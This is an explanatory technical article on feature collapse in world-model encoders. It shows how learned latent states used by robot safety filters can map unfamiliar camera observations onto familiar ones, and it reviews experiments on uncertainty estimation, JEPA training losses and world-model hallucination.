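# Feature collapse in world-model encoders: how unfamiliar observations are mapped to familiar latent states

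## How a safety filter uses a learned latent state

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to the actions of a robot or other agent. Engineers train it on recorded camera images and the commands the robot carried out between them. The robot can then use the model to predict what an action will do before taking it. Because images are large and mostly redundant, many world models work with compressed versions of them. A neural network called the encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the latent dynamics model, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. This saves a great deal of computation, but any information the encoder leaves out of the latent state is unavailable to later calculations. An encoder can even give an unfamiliar image nearly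 the same latent state as a familiar one, a fault that researchers call feature collapse.

The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it broadly enough to include video generators, learned simulators and predictive dynamics models. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes video generators: the model must infer a latent state from observations and model how that state evolves under actions. The safety filters described below need a world model in the narrower sense because they have to compare the consequences of different actions.

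### From a camera image to a latent state

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a simulated Dubins car, seen from above, that has to avoid an obstacle. A Dubins car moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. This one travels at 1 metre per second and chooses, every twentieth of a second, between going straight and turning left or right at 1.25 radians per second. The obstacle is a disc of radius 0.5 metres in the middle of a square two metres wide. The example is useful because a conventional program can compute exactly which positions and headings are safe, so the learned system can be checked against the correct answers.

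The learned system receives the car's heading and a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, but not the car's position. At three values per pixel, the image contains 49,152 numbers. In a follow-up on the same kind of car, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) compress an image of that size into a latent state of 544 numbers, about one for every 90 in the image.

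Their world model follows the design of Dreamer, a learning algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. At each time step, before the new image arrives, a recurrent network uses the previous latent state and the action just executed to update a running memory of the episode, which consists of 512 numbers for the car. A predictor then produces 32 more numbers from the memory alone. The memory and these predicted numbers together form the predicted latent state, ẑ. When the image arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce its own version of the 32 numbers. The memory and the encoder's numbers together form the actual latent state, z. A decoder can turn z back into an image, and a failure classifier turns it into a score. The recurrent network then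 takes z and the next action to begin the next time step.

The encoder never works from the image alone. At each step, a new image directly changes only 32 of the latent state's 544 numbers. The other 512 carry information from earlier images and actions.

All the parts of Dreamer's world model are trained together on a loss with three terms. The first trains the decoder and its companion networks to reproduce the image and a few task signals from the latent state. The second trains the dynamics predictor to match the numbers that the encoder produces. The third, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce numbers that the dynamics predictor can match. Each term is an average over recorded experience, so none of them covers images that the recordings do not contain.

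### From a latent state to a decision

A latent safety filter is a monitor between a robot's ordinary controller and its motors. It uses the world model to check each proposed action and substitutes a backup if the action looks unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues build their filter in two layers.

The first layer covers only the present moment. It is a small classifier, l(z), trained on recorded observations that are each labelled as a failure or not. Its output is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. This is not enough for a moving car. At its speed and turning rate, the car's tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading straight for the centre of the disc must start turning while it is still just over half a metre from the edge. If it gets any closer before turning, a crash is certain, but l(z) is still positive while the image shows the car touching nothing.

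The second layer, the safety value function V, is there to catch those cases. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states failure has become unavoidable. Its defining equation is a recursion:

V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the dynamics model predicts after action a in state z, and the maximum runs over all available actions. The safety value V(z) is the lower of two numbers, the current score l(z) and the best safety value that any action can lead to. If l(z) is 0.6 and the three steering choices lead to values of −0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, then V(z) is 0.4, and one choice still avoids a crash. If the third value were −0.1 instead, V(z) would be −0.1, meaning that the car will crash whatever it does, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Because the same rule applies at every later state, V(z) is the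 lowest score the car will ever receive if it steers as safely as it can from now on.

Nakamura and colleagues also simulated a harder task, in which a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded accident, the classifier flagged only the final frame, step 28, when the red blocks lay flat, but V turned negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip.

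A program can solve the recursion exactly for a car with three coordinates by laying a grid over every position and heading, but no grid can cover 544 dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximate V by reinforcement learning, using a slightly modified equation that discounts the future so that repeated updates converge on a single answer. Learning on the real robot would require a great many crashes, so they train on sequences predicted by the dynamics model, called imagined trajectories. Each starts from the encoding of a randomly chosen recorded observation. The model then runs forward for 25 steps, using each predicted latent state as the next input, with no further camera images. The 25-step cap is meant to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recorded data.

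When the robot runs, the rule is short. The controller proposes an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state ẑ′, and the filter compares V(ẑ′) with a threshold ε:

- if V(ẑ′) > ε, the robot executes the proposed action;
- otherwise it executes the backup action, the one with the highest safety value.

In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 for the simulated blocks and 0.3 for a real arm, to leave room for numerical error and delay. The controller can be of any kind, including a person with a joystick.

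The filter works well when observations resemble its training data. After training on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering, the car's image-based value function separated safe from unsafe states almost as accurately as one trained on the true position and heading (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.984 and 0.987). The backup actions avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting states where that was still possible. In a test where the real arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles under a deliberately ill-trained controller, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 grasps to 4 of 15. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a camera-based version of the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with the filter running on an external graphics processor.

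The value function learns from a classifier that takes latent states and from imagined trajectories made up of them. The rule at run time also takes a predicted latent state. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would therefore only assure that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

### Ignorance, randomness and three kinds of novelty

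An input is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on whether one compares pixels or latent states. Two images that differ in thousands of pixels can have latent states that are close together.

Seo and colleagues added a second forbidden region, a rectangle, to the car's environment and trained the world model on drives that never entered it. When the model had to predict a drive into the rectangle, the decoded images showed the car enter it and, a moment later, appear in a safe spot elsewhere. A value function that learns from trajectories like this will score the approach to the rectangle as safe.

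The model lacks knowledge here that more recordings would supply, so its uncertainty is epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself. If the car's wheels slipped by a random centimetre at every step, no number of recordings would determine its next position exactly. It makes sense for a filter to treat the two differently, because a robot that backs away from every noisy but well-understood situation would complete few tasks.

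A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several dynamics models on the same data from different random starting weights. The models learn to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but training does not constrain them to agree where there are no data. The spread among their predictions is called the ensemble disagreement. Seo and colleagues trained ten such models for the car, and their filter treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right. Each model takes a latent state and an action as input, but not the image.

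Whether disagreement can reveal something unfamiliar therefore depends on how that thing enters the system, which can happen in at least three ways.

An unfamiliar action in a familiar scene is the easiest case, because the action goes straight into the dynamics models without passing through the encoder, so the ensemble can react to its unfamiliarity. The imagined drive into the rectangle is another example, since the car reaches an unrecorded place through a series of predicted steps and the encoder receives no unfamiliar image. The resulting errors can also be pessimistic. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one version of the car's world model only on drives that went straight or turned left, the filter marked states as unsafe even when a right turn would have saved the car.

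Changed physics is harder to detect when the image looks familiar. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a car's world model on 1,500 ordinary drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved one and a half times as fast. Their ensemble's disagreement score stayed low right up to the collision, with no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. If the latent state and the action are both ordinary, the ensemble's members all make the same prediction, even when changed physics makes it wrong. The error becomes measurable only when the next image arrives and its latent state is far from the predicted one.

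The remaining case is an unfamiliar image, such as one showing a second obstacle in a colour that no recording contains, or a person in the robot's path. The camera captures the evidence from the start, but it reaches the dynamics models only through the encoder. Seo and colleagues set most of this case aside by assuming that no visual distractions appear while the robot operates, though they did test some in a real game of Jenga. The disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold when the target block had a new colour, and the filter kept working. Scenes that looked very different from the training data pushed the disagreement above the threshold, which halted the robot. Some visual novelty therefore does get through an encoder, at least when the difference is large.

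Nakamura and colleagues trained a safety filter to prevent candy spills, using only red Skittles bags. When they replayed a spill-prone motion with green and purple bags and with a black cloth over the table, the filter prevented the spill each time. It failed on two varieties of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and differ in weight. They hypothesize that the encoder, a large pre-trained vision network, gives similar-looking bags similar latent states. This works well when the bags behave alike, but the dynamics model had no way to predict how a stiffer bag would move. If they are right, feature collapse helped the filter handle new wrapper colors but also kept it from recognizing bags it could not handle.

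An encoder can discard information that matters for safety. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a world model on camera images of a ball in a small maze with one movable block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The median distance in latent space between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between scenes from different pairs. The filter gave both scenes the same classification in all 600 pairs. The images did contain the information needed to tell the scenes apart, since a filter built on a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, classified both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of the pairs. A better filter on the first encoder's latent state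 would not have helped much, because any function of the latent state and the action gives the same output for the same action when two situations share a latent state.

The encoder left out the block in that maze even though the block had appeared somewhere in every training episode. An object that appears in no recording is, if anything, less likely to be represented in those few numbers. The encoder may therefore remove the unfamiliar part of an image before any other component receives it.

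## Why training lets an encoder discard what is new

Feature collapse is exact when an encoder E gives an unfamiliar input x′ and a familiar input x the same latent state, E(x′) = E(x). It is approximate when E(x′) is as close to E(x) as familiar latent states commonly are to one another. The approximate form matters more in practice because networks with continuous outputs rarely map two inputs to exactly the same state. A later component could in principle separate two states that have only approximately collapsed, but it would have to react to differences so small that they mean nothing among familiar inputs.

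The term "feature collapse" comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DUQ, an image classifier designed to reject images unlike its training data. DUQ learns one reference point per class among its features (the encoder's outputs), assigns each image to the nearest reference point and uses the distance as a measure of uncertainty. This works only if the features of unfamiliar images land far from every reference point. Training pulls the features of each training image towards the right point and away from the others, but it does not determine where the features of any other image land. The features of an unfamiliar image can therefore land among those of familiar ones, which the paper calls feature collapse.

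Several different phenomena have names similar to feature collapse. In neural collapse, which occurs in classifiers after long training, the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out symmetrically. This concerns familiar images and suits classification very well. Posterior collapse can affect models like Dreamer that pair an encoder with a predictor. The encoder's output then matches the prediction for every image, so the image adds no information. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) also describes total representation collapse, in which almost all observations get the same latent state.

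An engineer can detect posterior collapse and total collapse from the training data by checking whether the latent states change with the images at all. An encoder can pass that check and still have feature collapse, which shows up only on inputs the engineer doesn't have.

### An encoder with one adjustable weight

A very small encoder shows how this happens. Suppose each observation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder compresses them into one:

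z = x₁ + w·x₂

In the training data, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ is always 0. For example, x₁ could be the position of a known obstacle, and x₂ could be the brightness of a warning light that never came on while the engineers were recording.

Training changes w in proportion to the gradient of the loss L, which by the chain rule is dL/dw = (dL/dz)·x₂. Since x₂ is 0 in every example, this gradient is 0 whatever the loss measures, so the recordings do not constrain w.

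The final value of w then depends on weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. If each step multiplies w by 0.999, 5,000 steps reduce it from 0.1 to about 0.0007. The familiar input (0.4, 0) and the unfamiliar input (0.4, 3) then both give about 0.4, so the warning light has almost no effect on the encoder's output.

Without weight decay, w keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.1, the unfamiliar input gives 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, which is also the code for (0.7, 0), an ordinary observation with the obstacle somewhere else. The rest of the system will respond to a lit warning light as if the obstacle had moved. Only a large weight would expose the novelty. For example, w = 1 gives 3.4, far outside the familiar range. The encoder might start with such a weight by luck, but weight decay would shrink it toward zero.

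This example is only arithmetic, and how well it describes a real encoder is an open question. It is too pessimistic in one respect, because a real image encoder has no weight reserved for new objects. The filters that respond to the edges of familiar things also respond to the edges of unfamiliar ones, which may be why very strange scenes did trigger the alarm in the Jenga tests of Seo and colleagues. But a real encoder also has to discard far more information. A linear encoder that turned the car's 49,152 pixel values into 544 numbers would lose at least 48,608 independent directions of change. Training determines which directions the encoder keeps, and no ordinary loss term rewards keeping a direction along which the recordings never vary.

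### Classifiers and irrelevant detail

An encoder can also discard a feature that varied during training. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so it gives (1, 1000) the same confident answer as (1, 0), even though 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean of x₂.

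*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to classifiers trained on one kind of picture, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. All the pictures share a sensor and a general texture. Since these features don't help tell one class from another, the loss gives almost no gradient to preserve them, while weight decay discourages the network from keeping them. Colour jitter, a standard technique that randomly shifts the colours of training images, adds to the effect by teaching the network to disregard colour.

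In a network with 2,048 features, the features varied along only about as many effective directions as there were classes on six of eight datasets. The training objective seems to be responsible, because the number of directions also shrank when a network that already had rich features from a broad collection of images was fine-tuned on a single kind of picture.

The collapse was partial, however. In 28 of 30 data splits from those six datasets, unfamiliar images still had more of their feature vector outside the main class directions than familiar images did. The usual distance measures largely miss this difference because the differences between classes are much larger. Yang and colleagues prove that such measures lose their sensitivity once the features have collapsed in this way. Their case that training causes the collapse is weaker, because it rests on the measurements and on an argument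 about gradients that they work out formally only for a linear model.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim in *Domain Feature Collapse*, an earlier paper from the same group. They prove that a classifier which compresses its input as far as the labels allow will retain zero information about the features that define the kind of picture. They call this loss inevitable, which seems too strong. Real training doesn't reach that limit, as they acknowledge, and they extend the analysis to partial compression for that reason. Zero information also doesn't mean that the encoder can't detect a change in the feature. A feature that never varies in the training data carries no information over that data, whatever the encoder does with it. In the two-number example, the information about x₂ is zero whether w is 0 or 1, but the encoder hides the warning light only when w = 0. Something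 else, such as weight decay, has to push w towards 0.

Models trained on medical images often failed to tell those images from handwritten digits, which no person would confuse. Their false-positive rate was 53 per cent at the setting where the true-positive rate is 95 per cent. At that setting, pure guessing would give a false-positive rate of 95 per cent, and a perfect detector would give 0.

DUQ provides some evidence that sensitivity to the input helps prevent collapse. Van Amersfoort's group trained it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether its uncertainty could separate these from photographs of house numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.861, rising to 0.927 when they added a penalty that encourages the output to react to changes in the image. An ordinary classifier scored 0.906, better than DUQ without the penalty. The group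 suspects that pulling very different images of the same class towards one reference point encourages collapse, but did not test that explanation separately.

### An uncertainty method that rewards collapse

Even a training objective designed to measure uncertainty can encourage feature collapse. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a similarity function called a kernel. Its uncertainty grows as the similarity falls. Comparing images pixel by pixel isn't very informative, so deep kernel learning first passes each image through a neural encoder and compares the resulting features. Training adjusts the encoder and the Gaussian process together. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, found that this joint training can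 reward the encoder for collapsing its inputs.

Let K be the table of similarities among N training points after encoding, with 1s on the diagonal. Let s² be the overall scale of the process, r the noise level relative to that scale, and I the identity matrix. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the known answers y. Up to a constant, this is

log p(y) = −½ log |s²(K + rI)| − yᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹y / (2s²)

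where the vertical bars stand for a determinant. The second term measures how well the process fits the answers. The first is a complexity penalty, which normally discourages processes flexible enough to fit anything.

The scale s² is adjustable too. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives yᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹y = N·s². Substituting this into the second term turns it into −N/2, a constant that does not depend on the encoder. Once the scale is at its best value, the likelihood can improve only through a lower complexity penalty:

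(N/2) log s² + ½ log |K + rI|

If the encoder gives two training points the same features, two rows of K are identical and its determinant is zero. If the noise level also shrinks towards zero, the log-determinant approaches minus infinity and the likelihood grows without limit. In practice the network's limited capacity prevents this, but maximising the likelihood still pushes the encoder towards collapse.

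This proof, which its authors call informal, needs a qualification, because the best value of s² also depends on K. Suppose there are two training points, r = 0.01, and the encoder raises the similarity between the points from 0.5 to 0.99. The determinant of K + rI falls from 0.77 to 0.04 whatever the answers are. If both answers are 1, the full penalty falls from −0.54 to −2.30. If the answers are 1 and −1, the best s² rises from about 2 to 50, and the full penalty rises from 0.54 to 2.30. The objective therefore favors merging points when their answers agree but not when they conflict.

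More importantly for novelty detection, K contains only training points, so the proof does not show that points far from the training data will end up among the familiar ones. The 2021 paper describes the objective as pushing them there, but this is an inference, which the paper supports with two experiments.

In one experiment, an encoder was trained on two clusters of points in a plane, then tested on a grid of unrelated points around them. With no constraint, it mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from well outside the clusters ended up in the same place as one of them. A second experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. One deep-kernel method classified 93.6 per cent of the familiar images correctly but scored 0.498 at telling the two sets apart, no better than chance. The score rose to 0.959 with an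 encoder constrained to roughly preserve distances, the approach used in DUE, the method proposed in the same paper. But the constrained encoder also had a different architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

### What world-model losses leave out

Dreamer's training needs no class labels, and its decoder gives the encoder an incentive to keep visible detail. Any pressure to discard that detail must therefore come from another part of training. The third term of the loss, which ties the encoder's output to the prediction, is a plausible source. This term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

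If both distributions are bell curves with standard deviation 1, separating their centres by δ adds a penalty of δ²/2. A shift of 0.3 adds 0.045 and a shift of 3 adds 4.5, before the term's one-tenth weighting. Encoding an unpredicted detail therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction and other prediction losses by more than the weighted penalty. A large change to the scene usually does this, but a small object that covers a few dozen of the 16,384 pixels may not.

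The robot doesn't compute this loss while it operates, so the KL term can pull the latent state of a strange image towards the prediction only through the weights learned in training. An encoder that learned to stay close to the predictions may also do so when something unexpected appears, though this is a conjecture based on the form of the loss. One feature of Dreamer counts against it. Hafner and colleagues switch the KL term off whenever the divergence is below one nat (about 1.44 bits), so it does not penalize small departures from the prediction.

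Some designs also omit the decoder, which otherwise discourages the encoder from discarding image detail. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) removes it from a Dreamer-style model, so the loss no longer directly rewards preserving what the image looks like. It keeps the term that ties the encoder to the predictor and trains the model to predict the encoder's features for the next image. The model outperformed Dreamer on four tasks in which the camera shows only part of the environment.

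Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) do not reconstruct pixels. They train an encoder and a predictor to minimise the distance between the predicted next latent state and the one encoded from the next observation. An encoder that mapped every observation to the same latent state could reduce this distance to zero, so designers add something to keep the latent states spread out. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single extra term that pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution.

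An encoder can produce spread-out latent states and still omit information the controller needs. Suppose a system has two parts, one that grows by a fifth at every step unless the controller corrects it and one that halves at every step. An encoder that keeps only the second part can predict its own next latent state perfectly. If the second part follows a bell curve in the training data, the encoder can also meet the spread requirement by rescaling it. If the controller makes no corrections for 20 steps, the first part grows to 38 times its original size while the latent state settles near zero.

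Toso and colleagues prove that, for some unstable linear systems and some data, an encoder can minimise both loss terms while discarding every unstable part of the system. No controller that uses only the latent state can then stabilise the system. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026), concurrent work on linear systems, also finds that predicting forwards is not enough to preserve the unstable parts. Neither result shows that ordinary training will produce such an encoder.

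The experimental evidence is mixed. Toso's group trained JEPAs on images of a pole balancing on a cart. A simple feedback controller that used the latent state failed in all ten trials, but succeeded in all ten after the group added a loss for predicting the controller's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. But two planners that search through possible action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even without the extra loss. The original encoder must therefore have kept much of the information about the pole, though not in a form the simple controller could use.

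*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) describes a different bias. Backgrounds and lighting change slowly and are easy to predict, so an encoder can keep its prediction loss low by representing them and neglecting everything else. Such an encoder could fail to represent a new object on the floor even though it responds strongly to new wallpaper.

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues seems inconsistent with a general preference for slow features. The encoder dropped the block, which stayed still throughout each episode and so should have been an ideal slow feature. The training loss may explain this. It combined next-latent prediction with the action-reconstruction loss and had no term to keep the latent states spread out. A stationary block causes no prediction error whether or not the encoder represents it. The ball's pushes can't move the block either, so training the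 encoder to reconstruct them does little to make it represent the block. Toso's group proved a guarantee for this loss, but it covers only the parts of a system that actions can influence.

Mootz and colleagues also added a safety-label predictor to the world model's training. The resulting filter distinguished only 10 per cent of the scene pairs, compared with 86 per cent for the filter with a separate safety encoder. Training on safety labels was apparently not enough to make the encoder preserve these differences while the world model's other losses were shaping the same latent state.

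### Useful invariance and hidden novelty

Encoders are often meant to discard information, so that a robot, for example, doesn't have to relearn its task whenever the lighting changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a latent state that keeps geometry and contact while suppressing superficial visual detail may support more robust decisions than one that records every pixel.

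*JEPA-Bisim* trains an encoder for this kind of invariance directly. Its loss makes the distance between two latent states match the distance between their predicted successors. Two observations that lead to similar futures therefore get similar latent states, even if one has a checkerboard background and the other a smooth gradient. When the background of a maze changed at test time, an existing world model failed to reach the goal, while the JEPA-Bisim model succeeded with a latent state up to ten times smaller. This deliberate feature collapse suits a planner that has to cross the maze, but not a monitor that should report an unfamiliar scene.

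The training data cannot determine which behaviour is appropriate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the second number in the example input (1, 1000) might be a medical measurement, in which case such an extreme value is alarming, or the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, in which case the classifier is right to ignore it. The two cases can produce exactly the same training data, so someone has to supply the knowledge of what the number means.

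Defining a good latent state raises the same difficulty. Zhu calls a latent state "control sufficient" if it preserves the information necessary for optimal decisions. Which information is necessary depends on the environments the designer has in mind. For example, the floor's appearance is irrelevant to a walking robot until part of the floor is icy.

A network is too invariant when it ignores differences that matter after deployment. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to shortcuts. A classifier can do well on its training data by relying on accidental correlations and discarding much of the rest of its input. Its features may then fail to show that the inputs have changed.

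Making the encoder keep more information can have drawbacks, and it does not always improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) added a decoder to their networks so that the features had to retain more of the image. The networks became better at detecting unfamiliar images, but close to the training data their uncertainty predicted their performance less clearly. For DUQ, the penalty that improved its separation of photographs from house numbers lowered its accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent. On a second task, telling pictures of clothing from handwritten digits, a light penalty raised the detection score from 0.948 to 0.955, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 0.932.

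The experiments in *Domain Feature Collapse* show the conflict most clearly. Yang and colleagues compared a large pre-trained network, left unchanged, with one fine-tuned on each dataset. The unchanged network was excellent at spotting the wrong kind of picture, with a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent, but poor at spotting an unfamiliar class within the right kind, with a rate of 79.7 per cent. The fine-tuned network's rates were 38.9 and 61.8 per cent, respectively. The group argued that one set of features could not do both jobs well and used a separate network for each.

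A later paper by Yang and colleagues, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, weakens their own argument. They trained a single network to classify images while also reproducing the parts of a pre-trained network's features that don't distinguish the classes. With a nearest-neighbour detector, the average false-positive rate on the wrong kind of picture fell by 12.87 percentage points, while classification accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes held steady or improved slightly. Training therefore discards at least some information that the network could keep without doing worse at its task.

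## What image-trained world models do with unseen scenes

How much these training pressures matter depends on what a trained encoder does with scenes that were not in its training recordings. Hansen and Wang (2026) tested this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They collected 427 hours of simulated video from 210 control tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

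The model follows Dreamer 4, a successor to the Dreamer design. Hansen and Wang first trained an encoder and a decoder together, as a pair called a tokenizer. They then froze the tokenizer and trained the dynamics model on its latent states. Each frame has 224 by 224 pixels, and its latent state has 4,096 numbers, about one for every 37 pixel values in the frame.

In the first stage, the training program hid a random share of each frame, up to 90 per cent, and scored the decoder only on the hidden parts. A tokenizer trained this way learns to fill gaps with whatever usually appeared there in the recordings.

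### A maze with the wrong walls

Hansen and Wang call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from what really happens. They call the error perceptual hallucination when it occurs before the model predicts anything, because the tokenizer's reconstruction already differs from the image. In their example, the tokenizer reconstructs an unseen maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then computes every later step in the wrong maze. Training the tokenizer to fill gaps might encourage this, though Hansen and Wang did not test that explanation.

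Faults can also arise later, during prediction. The predicted future may hardly depend on the action, or a long prediction may drift into something impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

To measure reconstructions, Hansen and Wang used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

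where MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. Every extra 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error. The tokenizer averaged 38.29 dB on ten tasks from its training set and 17.34 dB on the ten unseen ones. Those figures correspond to squared errors of roughly 0.00015 and 0.018, a factor of about 125. A typical pixel was off by about 1 per cent of the brightness range in the familiar tasks and by about 14 per cent in the unfamiliar ones.

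### Where the information goes missing

Hansen and Wang then recorded 50 episodes of random actions in each new task and retrained the model on them. They judged the predicted video by its PSNR gain, the number of decibels by which it beats a trivial forecast that repeats the last real frame. Before retraining, the gain was -12.52 dB. Retraining only the dynamics model raised it to -11.29 dB, still far worse than the trivial forecast. When they retrained the tokenizer as well, the gain rose to +2.66 dB.

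Retraining on the new recordings made the dynamics model's predictions depend more on the action. Giving it the wrong actions multiplied its prediction error by 1.73, up from 1.29 before retraining. But the encoder and decoder were unchanged, and together they reconstructed real frames at only 17.21 dB, so even a perfect prediction of the next latent state would have produced a poor image.

The tokenizer was therefore the bottleneck for predicted images. It is less clear whether the tokenizer was also the bottleneck for control, because Hansen and Wang give no planning score for the version in which they retrained only the dynamics model.

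The comparison also doesn't separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's. The encoder might have given the new maze its own latent state, which the decoder then drew as an old maze. Only a measurement on the encoder's side can settle this. *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) made one on a different model, LeWorldModel, measuring how far each situation lay from the training data and testing whether that distance predicted planning failures. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random failure ranks above a random success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

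In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, distances between features inside the encoder scored 0.76 at detecting novelty, while distances between the final latent states scored 0.44, slightly worse than chance. In that model, at least, the encoder's internal features contained information about novelty that was mostly lost before its output.

Fang and colleagues then added a loss that makes distances between latent states follow the distances between those inner features, and changed the term that keeps the latent states spread out. In a two-room navigation task, success rose from 41.2 to 61.0 per cent on the less familiar half of the episodes and from 74.8 to 87.0 per cent on the more familiar half, so better handling of novelty probably explains only part of the gain.

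### Filling the gaps with data

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, concentrated in situations with few recordings. Their simplest remedy changes only how often training uses each recording. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26 per cent of the total and the 20 with the fewest only 0.7 per cent, so Hansen and Wang drew examples evenly across tasks instead of across frames. On held-out recordings from the 200 training tasks, this improved reconstructions by 0.44 dB and predicted video by 0.88 dB. Reweighting adds no new scenes to the training data, however, and on the ten unseen tasks reconstruction quality fell from 17.34 to 17.12 dB.

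New recordings helped far more, and Hansen and Wang compared several ways of making them. In the curiosity-driven method, the world model predicts the outcomes of many action sequences, and a program scores each outcome for signs of hallucination. The agent then carries out the sequence with the highest score, which takes it where the model is likely to be wrong. The table gives results on the ten new tasks after retraining both the tokenizer and the dynamics model. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that acts at random scores 0.118.

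| Recordings added | Reconstruction (dB) | Gain of predicted video (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | -12.52 | 0.276 |
| No actions at all | 34.74 | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity-driven | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 37.91 | +4.02 | 0.390 |

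Fifty curiosity-driven episodes per task brought the planning score to about 90 per cent of what expert or human recordings achieved. This is good evidence that coverage matters. It is weaker evidence on whether a different architecture would also help, since Hansen and Wang trained only one, and all of the tasks were simulated. The remedy also requires someone to know which new scenes are coming, whereas a safety filter has to deal with an unfamiliar scene the first time it appears.

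One way to prepare for unseen scenes is to use a tokenizer trained on a much wider range of images. Hansen and Wang tested four, and the best, from the open video generator Wan 2.1, reached 36.45 dB on the ten familiar tasks and 36.62 dB on the ten unseen ones. Like their own tokenizer, it uses 4,096 numbers per frame, so the size of the latent state can't explain why theirs reached only 17 dB on the unseen tasks. After retraining on those tasks, their tokenizer reached 38.04 dB, slightly better than Wan's.

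However, they compared the borrowed tokenizers only on reconstruction and did not train a world model on top of one. Wan's reconstructions were as good on the unseen tasks as on the others, so with a general tokenizer like this, a large reconstruction error would no longer identify scenes the dynamics model has never trained on.

### What accurate reconstruction proves

A decoder gives one output for each latent state. If it reproduces two different images accurately, their latent states cannot be identical. Suppose the images are a distance d apart and each reconstruction is within e of its original. The two reconstructions are then at least d − 2e apart. If the decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the latent states must be at least

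(d − 2e) / L

apart. With a large L, that minimum can be tiny. Accurate reconstruction therefore rules out exact feature collapse but not the approximate kind, which also limits what a reconstruction loss can achieve as an addition to training.

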